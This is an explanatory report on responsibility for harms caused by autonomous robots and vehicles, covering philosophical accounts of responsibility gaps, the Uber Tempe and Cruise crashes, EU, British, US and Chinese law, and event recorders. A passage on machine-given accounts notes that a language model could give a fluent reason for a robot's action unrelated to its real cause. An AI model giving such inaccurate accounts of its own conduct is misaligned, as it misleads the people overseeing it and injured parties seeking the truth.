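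Another way to resist the second premise is to spread responsibility over many people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command makes this possible. Spreading responsibility helps when several people each did something wrong. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, for instance, a crew member had left doors open and nobody had checked them, so the difficulty was how to divide the blame. Spreading responsibility doesn't help when everyone took reasonable care, because then nobody is to blame.

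The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the third premise, that nobody could appropriately punish a machine. The handbook chapter leaves the question open for future machines. It imagines a scientist who gradually replaces all of a person's neurons with chips that do the same work. If that person could still feel pain afterwards, being made of chips would not rule out pain in a robot. But feeling pain is not enough for blame, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase. There is no good reason to think that the home robots now on sale can even feel pain.

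### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken, only one of which concerns blame. The table illustrates them with examples about care robots.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the patient still got the wrong tablets |
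| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | A nurse can't tell a patient why the robot she relied on skipped a dose |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a forum | A council allocates robots with a supplier's software and can't say how it ranks applicants |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers assume that the safety of medicines is another team's job |

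Large bureaucracies and companies can also produce these gaps without any AI. A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. If a fund automatically compensates every injured patient, the woman gets her money, but the nurse still can't explain what happened and the engineers may feel even less responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that a new technical or legal tool will be enough "solutionism". They prefer what they call "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. Their article only sketches how to do this.

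Some gaps in culpability may be acceptable. A bridge can collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal to treat AI the same way, provided its makers reduce the risk as far as technology allows and don't concentrate it on particular people. They agree that some gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, but they doubt that anyone can yet say what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers can for bridges.

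The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option does some wrong, as when two patients fall at the same moment and there is time to lift only one. The person who decides may carry a heavy burden afterwards, and handing the decision to a machine can spare her that burden. This reasoning doesn't excuse the wrong tablets, because the right choice there was obvious. A company could also abuse the argument by describing the results of its own cost-cutting as tragic.

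The handbook chapter adds that people can often achieve the purposes of blame in other ways. Engineers can correct a fault without punishing anyone, and a funeral can honour a victim's worth. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to work for safety. Accountability also carries a risk. Cranefield and Oren cite research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions became more cautious about change.

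### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

When it is unclear who deserves blame, people may blame the person nearest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that she only partly controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. According to Winfield and colleagues, the idea comes from a study of accidents in aviation, the nuclear industry and autonomous vehicles.

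A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a test of this idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software's classification of her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its developers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard.

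The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was some 110 metres away when it first detected her. Even with a 1.5-second delay before braking, a car at that speed can stop in under 60 metres on a dry road. Software that had recognised the danger early could therefore have prevented the collision.

The operator had been looking at her phone during the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Herzberg's decision to cross there, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and failures by Uber. The company had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators too little and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine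 that nearly always works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

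Elish's idea only partly fits this outcome. The operator had a steering wheel and a brake but neglected her job, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that runs for hours without their help. Uber relied on such monitoring for safety, then removed the second person who could have helped. Investigators found that the operator, Uber and the state all helped cause the crash, but only the operator faced criminal punishment.

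The two sides differed partly because they asked different questions. Winfield and colleagues explain that accident investigators look for ways to improve safety, and that aviation keeps their evidence separate from blame and legal claims so that people will speak openly. The NTSB's list of Uber's failures therefore doesn't prove that the company committed a crime, though it does show that punishing the operator left much of what went wrong unaddressed.

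A home robot's instructions could put its owner in a similar position by telling her to check every label. If the robot then brings the wrong bottle, the maker can reply that she failed to check. But if she bought the robot because she can't read small print, she is unlikely to notice when it misreads a label. Matthias noticed this difficulty with machines that diagnose cancer in places without a specialist, where requiring a specialist to confirm each result would defeat the machine's purpose.

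### Accounts given by machines

The family might also want to question the robot itself. Cranefield and Oren propose designing software agents, including those that control robots, to give accounts and to demand them from others. To give an account, an agent reports what it did, answers questions about it, and then receives a judgement, which may include changes to how it works.

In one invented example, robots from several countries help after an earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot and then meets an obstacle missing from its map, so the supplies arrive hours late. A human operator asks why it didn't request a new survey from the air. The robot answers that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so they can fly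 more often. A few days later several drones break down, and a supervisor finds that the operator had not consulted a technician.

This exchange is more useful than a log because the operator can base each question on the last answer. It goes smoothly because the robot follows an explicit rule that it can quote. A vision-language-action model has no such rule about brown bottles. A language model could produce a fluent reason for the robot's choice, but that reason might have nothing to do with what caused the arm to move. Shi and DiFranzo warn about systems that act and also generate the explanations and checks used to justify their actions. A forum would need to compare the robot's account with data from an event recorder that the explaining software can't alter.

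Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda and have not tested a finished system. The open problems include what an agent should record before anyone knows which questions will be asked, and how to condense that record so a person can use it.

Even a robot that solved these problems would not be the actor in Bovens's sense, because it would not bear the consequences. An engineer can change its rules or retrain its network, which may prevent the next mistake but does not punish the robot. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a robot can be causally responsible for what it does in the physical world, but assigns moral responsibility to the people who develop, deploy and use it. Matthias has also come to stress the role of companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

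The two positions are compatible as long as the robot's account is used as evidence about what people did. They conflict if a company has the robot apologize and answer for the harm in the company's place. The robot may be able to tell the family why it chose the bottle on the left, but only the maker can explain why it sold a robot that didn't check barcodes.

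## Laws on who answers for an autonomous machine

The law mostly determines whether the maker ever has to explain why its robot didn't check barcodes. Some laws impose duties on a company before it may sell a machine, and the company answers to assessors and market authorities for meeting them. Others require it to report accidents to a regulator. A third kind gives an injured person a claim to compensation, which is usually the only way the family can ask its own questions, through a court.

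### Duties before sale in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Their makers must manage risks, check training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be adequately accurate, robust and secure.

AI can be high-risk because of its use, as with software that screens job applicants, or because it is part of a product that other EU safety law covers. Robots mostly fall into the second group. To be in this group, the AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that working near people is not enough to put a robot in this group.

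The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk uses and those for products because the technical standards were not ready. The duties for high-risk uses had been due to start in August 2026, and those for products a year later.

| Date | EU law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, first part | Makers report security holes that attackers are exploiting |
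| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | New rules for products marketed after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Replaces the machinery directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, high-risk uses | Duties for uses such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, AI in products | Duties for AI in medical devices, toys and lifts, among others; latest date for matching machinery rules |

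In July, the same regulation moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's list of products, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where they don't. Section B also includes cars and aircraft. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's law on the safe design of machines. It will use delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

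EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should in principle need only one conformity assessment instead of two, though the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The Commission has to carry over the duties on manufacturers, including logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The duties it has to carry over do not include those the AI Act places on organisations that use high-risk systems, such as a care home's duty to assign competent people to oversee a robot. Workplace law covers some of these duties, but a resident's family will have one fewer provision to rely on.

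It isn't obvious which product law covers the medicine robot. It looks like machinery, but the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment, and a maker could argue that a machine for household chores is a household appliance. Radio equipment is still in Section A, so the AI Act could then apply directly. If the maker sells the robot as an aid for patients, it may count as a medical device. Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026), a law firm's analysis of surgical robots, explains that medical devices also stayed in Section A.

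Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The network that identifies which bottle holds "my evening tablets" is there for convenience, so it doesn't meet the first condition, but it probably meets the second because a mistake can put someone in hospital.

Even then, the robot may not count as high-risk. For robots, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment mainly when machine learning performs a safety function. A maker that leaves safety to a simple conventional controller, as engineers recommend, may therefore avoid the high-risk duties for the network that chooses the bottle. The Commission is writing guidance on classification, which another law firm, CMS, expected by the end of 2026 in its overview *Physical AI*.

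For products that stay under the Act, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption is less useful to a maker that regularly replaces its robots' control network, since such a replacement may be a significant enough change to end the exemption.

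### An audit of a hospital robot

Auditors have no established standards for checking a learning robot against these requirements. In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) developed an auditing method and tried it on robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. The robots use reinforcement learning, in which control software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards for good results.

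The researchers turned legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into criteria that an auditor can check at each stage of the robot's life. They had to allow for several organisations sharing responsibility, and for the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and hospital-specific rules applying at once. They found that an audit supports compliance and improves the system if it starts early.

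The audit could not establish from simulation whether the robot would be safe in a real duct. If the simulator leaves out damp dust that makes the wheels slip, even three million flawless runs will not test how the robot handles slipping. Learned control is also opaque, which makes safety harder to establish. Lucaj and colleagues conclude that existing audit methods, developed mainly for ordinary software and for models trained on labelled examples, are not sufficient for robots like these. A robot could therefore have all its documents in order and still fail in ways that nobody has tested, which makes monitoring after sale especially important.

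### Approval in Britain and self-certification in the United States

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company answerable to the regulator for how each self-driving car drives. Before the government authorises a vehicle, a company must take on the role of "authorised self-driving entity" and show that it has the money and competence to fulfil it. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter benchmark than the average human driving used in Waymo's crash comparison.

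A person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors generally can't charge her over how the car drove itself, but she must still insure the car and take over when it properly warns her. For cars with nobody in that role, a licensed operator takes on further duties. The Act would not have protected Uber's operator in Tempe, because a car does not count as driving itself if someone has to monitor it in order to step in.

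Most of this scheme is not yet operating. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The Act covers only road vehicles, so a robot in a British home falls under general product law. The EU's new machinery requirements will apply directly in Northern Ireland, according to a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, so the same robot could need to meet different rules there than in Great Britain.

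The United States has no comparable federal approval process. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a vehicle later proves unsafe. States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads, so California's Department of Motor Vehicles was able to bar Waymo from freeways. One state may therefore allow a company to operate on terms that another would refuse.

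### China's guidelines and planned standard

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Their principles include privacy, safety under human oversight, and accountability for misconduct, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Developers should let people pause, adjust or end a robot's actions. Robots must carry visible marks identifying them as robots, and those for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should not manipulate their users' emotions.

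Two days later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put forward plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists their subjects, which include mechanical safety, sensitive personal data and data recording. The ethics standard would require informed consent and automatic safeguards in private settings. Robots would have to encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set time limits, and whoever scraps a robot would have to erase its data permanently.

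Each robot would also have a tamper-proof identity code, so investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The standard would set duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. The Chinese robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it.

None of these standards is in force. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December. Legal Daily's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* reports that the ministry is consulting on the plan to write the standards, so the final requirements may differ. A finished standard would be much stronger than the guidelines, because Chinese law prohibits the sale of products that violate a mandatory national standard.

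If an unfamiliar robot knocked someone over in a shopping centre, an identity code would help the victim identify the robot, but it would not show which part or program failed. To find that out, investigators would need data from the accident, and timed deletion might not leave them enough.

### Duties to report accidents

In the United States, the main federal duty specific to automated driving is to report crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, or driver assistance if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, and lets them report some less serious ones monthly.

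Teoh and colleagues calculated Waymo's crash rate from these reports. A regulator can use them to find faults that recur across a fleet, but the reports don't establish who answers for the driving. NHTSA can penalise a company for an incomplete report, as it did Cruise, but the order gives an injured cyclist neither money nor a right to question the company. It also doesn't cover home robots.

When a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, police have no driver to ticket. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets them issue a notice to the manufacturer instead. British law goes further by naming the responsible company in advance. That company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information, and its managers can also be prosecuted. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

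The European Union's newest reporting duty for robots took effect on 11 September 2026. It requires makers of connected products to report security holes that attackers are actively exploiting, with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, as CMS explains. This would cover a flaw that a stranger is using to watch through the robot's camera, but not a robot's mistaking one brown bottle for another. The Commission has to extend certain AI Act duties to machinery by August 2028, including the duty to report serious incidents.

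### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. Like them, it makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm the product causes, even if nobody was careless. Courts can therefore award compensation without settling the philosophical dispute over who deserves blame for what a machine has learned. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products put on the market after that date, while the old rules still apply to robots put on the market earlier.

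Under those rules, lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a product. The new directive expressly includes it. The firm that supplied the robot's control network can therefore be liable as the maker of a defective component, along with the firm that built the robot. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

The directive also covers defects that arise after the sale. Makers have long been able to escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They can no longer do so if the defect comes from a software update under their control, or from their failure to provide an update needed to keep the product safe. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to go on learning affects its safety. A maker that designs a robot to learn new behaviour can't escape responsibility for that behaviour simply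 because the robot learned it in its owner's home.

Proving a defect used to be a serious obstacle. *Liability regimes in the age of AI (2022)* describes a fleet of street-cleaning robots. Separate learning programs find litter, locate the robot, detect obstacles and plan its path, while an employee supervises several robots from a control centre. A pedestrian hit by one of the robots would have little chance of finding out which program had failed, or whether the employee should have stepped in.

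Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply, if the product violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

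A further presumption applies when the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the case even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't compensate someone merely for being filmed in the bathroom by a robot; she would have to claim under the GDPR. Nor does it make a care home liable for carelessly using a robot that isn't defective. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, but the EU dropped it in 2025, so such claims depend on national law.

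### A claim for the wrong tablets

Suppose the woman with Parkinson's disease lives in Munich and bought her robot in March 2027. The maker is in California and the importer is in Hamburg. In October, an update changed how the robot recognises objects, and in November the robot brought her the heart medicine. She claims €40,000 for her injury and lost earnings.

The new rules apply if her robot first came onto the EU market after 9 December 2026. If the importer had supplied that particular robot to a shop in November 2026, the old rules would apply, even though she bought it in March.

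She can sue the maker, the importer and, if the recognition software was defective, its supplier. She can recover the full €40,000 from any company that is liable, and the liable companies can then divide the cost among themselves. She therefore avoids the problem of many hands, because she doesn't have to work out each company's share of the blame.

Her evidence includes the hospital's report, photographs of the two bottles and the request stored in the robot's app. The EU's Data Act also gives users access to data that their connected products generate. If this evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose its tests of the October update and any similar complaints. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

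Suppose the tests show that the robot mixed up similar bottles once in 10,000 deliveries before the update and 20 times in 10,000 after it. The share of mix-ups that would not have happened without the update is then

(20 − 1) / 20 = 95%.

These figures make it likely that the update caused her injury, so the court could presume the link even if nobody can explain why the network chose the bottle on the left that evening. If the rate had risen only from 10 to 15 in 10,000, the update would account for only one third of cases, and she would do better to argue that the robot had been defective all along.

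The maker might reply that its robot still confuses medicines less often than human carers do. This would help its case but not settle it, because the legal test is how much safety people are entitled to expect. The court also considers how the maker presented the robot and who it is for. If the advertisements showed the robot bringing tablets to elderly people, a line in the manual telling them to check every label would probably carry little weight.

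The maker can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, since it controlled the update. Where national law allows, it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard here because the problem with look-alikes was already known. The pharmacist's choice of similar bottles doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured woman, though her own carelessness might. If the court attributed a fifth of the harm to it, she would receive €32,000. The maker can't exclude its liability in its terms of use.

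She may get compensation and see the maker's test results if the case goes to judgement, but only the money if she settles early. The neighbour could bring a similar claim if the robot's arm hit her, even though she never bought the robot or agreed to its terms.

### Benavides v. Tesla and the British insurance rule

In the United States, compensation depends mostly on state law. The best-known recent verdict concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and adjusts speed but requires the driver to watch the road throughout.

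On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their lawyers argued, among other things, that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

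In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. The $42.6 million in compensation is only Tesla's share, so the jury put the full losses at about $129 million.

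Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only for its own share of the fault. Under the EU's directive, a carmaker liable for a defect would owe the victims full compensation even if a driver was also at fault. On the jury's valuation, that would be $129 million, three times what Tesla owes in compensation. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of the total American award.

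Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which had not ruled by August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief by business groups, who object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard.

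Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to overturn the verdict. If the court upholds liability, the three states want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would be about $128 million, and the company would owe about $170 million in all.

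The verdict shows a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver was plainly inattentive. It does not bind other courts and is an uncertain guide to robotaxi cases. A robotaxi has no driver to take 67% of the responsibility, but an injured person would usually still have to prove that the car was defective or that the company was negligent.

British law will make it easier for people injured by self-driving cars to get compensation. Under a 2018 act, the car's insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims have to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that its software was defective. They will probably be paid sooner than Benavides's family, who are still in court more than seven years after the crash. They may also learn less about what went wrong, because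 the dispute over the software will be between the insurer and the manufacturer.

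## Accident records and their conflict with privacy

A court order to disclose evidence is of little use if the robot kept no record of what it was doing. An event recorder is a device or program that stores what a machine sensed, decided and did, so that others can reconstruct an accident. In a home, the record that best explains an accident may also intrude most on the residents' privacy.

### The ethical black box

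In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. They chose the word "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such robots without a recorder.

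Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. One entry identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person with contact details. The rest describe what the robot did, and can include:

- the position each motor was told to take and the position it reached
- battery level and readings from touch, infrared, temperature and motion sensors
- still pictures and sound clips
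- the user's commands and the robot's replies
- the robot's decisions, each stored as a code with a reason if there is one.

Storing both the commanded and actual motor positions helps to locate a fault. When a robot knocks over a bottle, the motor or joint is suspect if the arm was not where the software had sent it, and otherwise the software is. The field that records why the robot acted is less useful when its control is learned. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left because it has detected an obstacle, but a vision-language-action model has no such reason to store.

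By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera picture every ten seconds. It stores commands when they arrive. A hand that moves at half a metre per second travels a metre in two seconds, so it could hit someone and be back in place before the next entry.

The draft sets no retention period. The recorder overwrites its oldest entries when its memory is full, so the size of the memory determines how far back the record goes. If a picture takes up 0.3 megabytes, taking one every ten seconds uses about 2.6 gigabytes a day, and a 64-gigabyte card holds about 25 days of pictures. If a maker fits a larger card to help investigators, the recorder also keeps more pictures of the owner's home.

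The operational data are all optional except for the size of each entry, the times and a checksum, so a maker could leave out everything else and still comply. That is understandable in a first draft published for comment, but a law based on the draft would have to specify which data are compulsory.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues explain that investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield's group has staged a series of accidents to test recorders and methods of investigation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one involving a motorised frame that a worker wears on his arms to lift boxes.

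Volunteers acted out the story in a laboratory in Bristol in February 2024. In it, Paul wears the exoskeleton and Mike supervises him. They quarrel and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box hits him in the face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Other volunteers played a second supervisor, the manager and a paramedic, and a researcher played the manufacturer's representative.

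Two investigators, who had not seen the performance and knew only what type of robot was involved, inspected the scene and interviewed everyone. Then they read the log. It was designed to store twelve values every second, covering the activity of Paul's arm muscles, the resulting commands to the motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow joint.

The witnesses disagreed about the accident that injured Paul. His manager suspected that he had been too upset to control the exoskeleton, while Paul insisted that it had stopped responding. Every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the accident, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. The log therefore supported Paul's account over his manager's suspicion.

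The log was less help with the scuffle. Mike accused Paul of pushing him with the machine's extra strength, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul's denial, but a fault had kept the muscle readings out of the log, so the investigators couldn't be sure.

A row of zeros can also mean that the recorder has failed. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, which is too strong, since it also recommends a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators found the data hard to interpret without an expert on exoskeletons. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, though they warned that a log can mislead because it records only part of what happened.

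The exercise can't show how much the log improved the investigation, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. For safety, the organisers cut the power while Paul was not moving a box, so the data differ from those of a real failure under load. The biggest limitation is that nobody risked losing a job, a licence or a lawsuit. The investigators routinely got the log, and role-play can't show whether a company would be as open after a real accident.

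### The Cruise crash, second by second

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) submitted both firms' reports to California's Public Utilities Commission.

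At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove forward. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
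| 0.8 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.8 after | It comes to a stop that lasts less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.8 to 8.8 after | It pulls forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good |

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan but had not accounted for a possible collision between them. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only by starting to brake at the moment she landed, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But it found that, in the next seven seconds, an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

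The robotaxi drove on because its software had calculated her position incorrectly. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate collisions could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the impact as a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was programmed to pull over after this kind of side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

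Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but didn't identify or track them, and it never recognised that a person was under the car. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

The draft standard's default recording rates, which are meant for slower robots, would have been too low for a crash like this. A camera that takes one picture every ten seconds has about a 30% chance of taking none during the seven seconds of dragging. Motor readings every two seconds would almost certainly miss a stop of less than a tenth of a second, so the log would seem to show one continuous movement. Cruise had much better data, including a 45-second video from nine cameras.

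### What Cruise knew and what it reported

Cruise had a 14-second clip within minutes, but it ended before the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., an employee who had examined other data told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. The full video had been available since 2:14, but nobody was told until 6:28. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company's meetings with officials that day.

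Cruise met NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, at 10:30. The dragging was listed as the "biggest issue" in notes from the preparatory meeting. Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions, on the theory that the video needed no explanation. The internet connection was poor, the regulators didn't see the whole recording, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. About an hour later, it filed the written report that was due within a day of the crash. The rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but the report left out the dragging. A paralegal who said he hadn't known about the dragging wrote the draft. He sent it for approval to senior staff, including a lawyer who had taken part in the preparatory meeting. None of them discussed adding the dragging to the report.

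In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for news of the incident and of the woman, but the one who replied thought the question was only about her medical condition. Cruise did not include the fact that the car had pulled the woman forward in its crash reports until the third, on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for it. A recall report that Cruise had submitted to NHTSA the day before contained the same information. On the day after the crash, Cruise's press staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior members of the team had learned that this was false.

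Cruise had an excellent record of the crash, and NHTSA had a copy the next day, but Cruise still didn't give a truthful account. Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires a company to explain its conduct. Shi and DiFranzo likewise regard logs as evidence for that process, not a substitute for it. The recording was still valuable, because NHTSA found the dragging by watching it. If the regulator had relied on the written report alone, Cruise's omission might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

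California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says Cruise showed it only part of the video at their meeting. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remember the full version being shown, one agrees with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not settle the matter. Cruise had no reliable record of what it had shown the regulator, even though the car's behaviour was documented to a fraction of a second.

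On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise then halted driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. In December it cut its workforce by 24%, and eleven employees who had been involved in the briefings left.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. Losing its permit was probably a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

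The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. The admission establishes that Cruise's report was false and that the company accepted criminal responsibility for it, but it doesn't prove what each employee intended, because companies also have reasons to accept a charge without a trial.

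### Logs that reveal tampering

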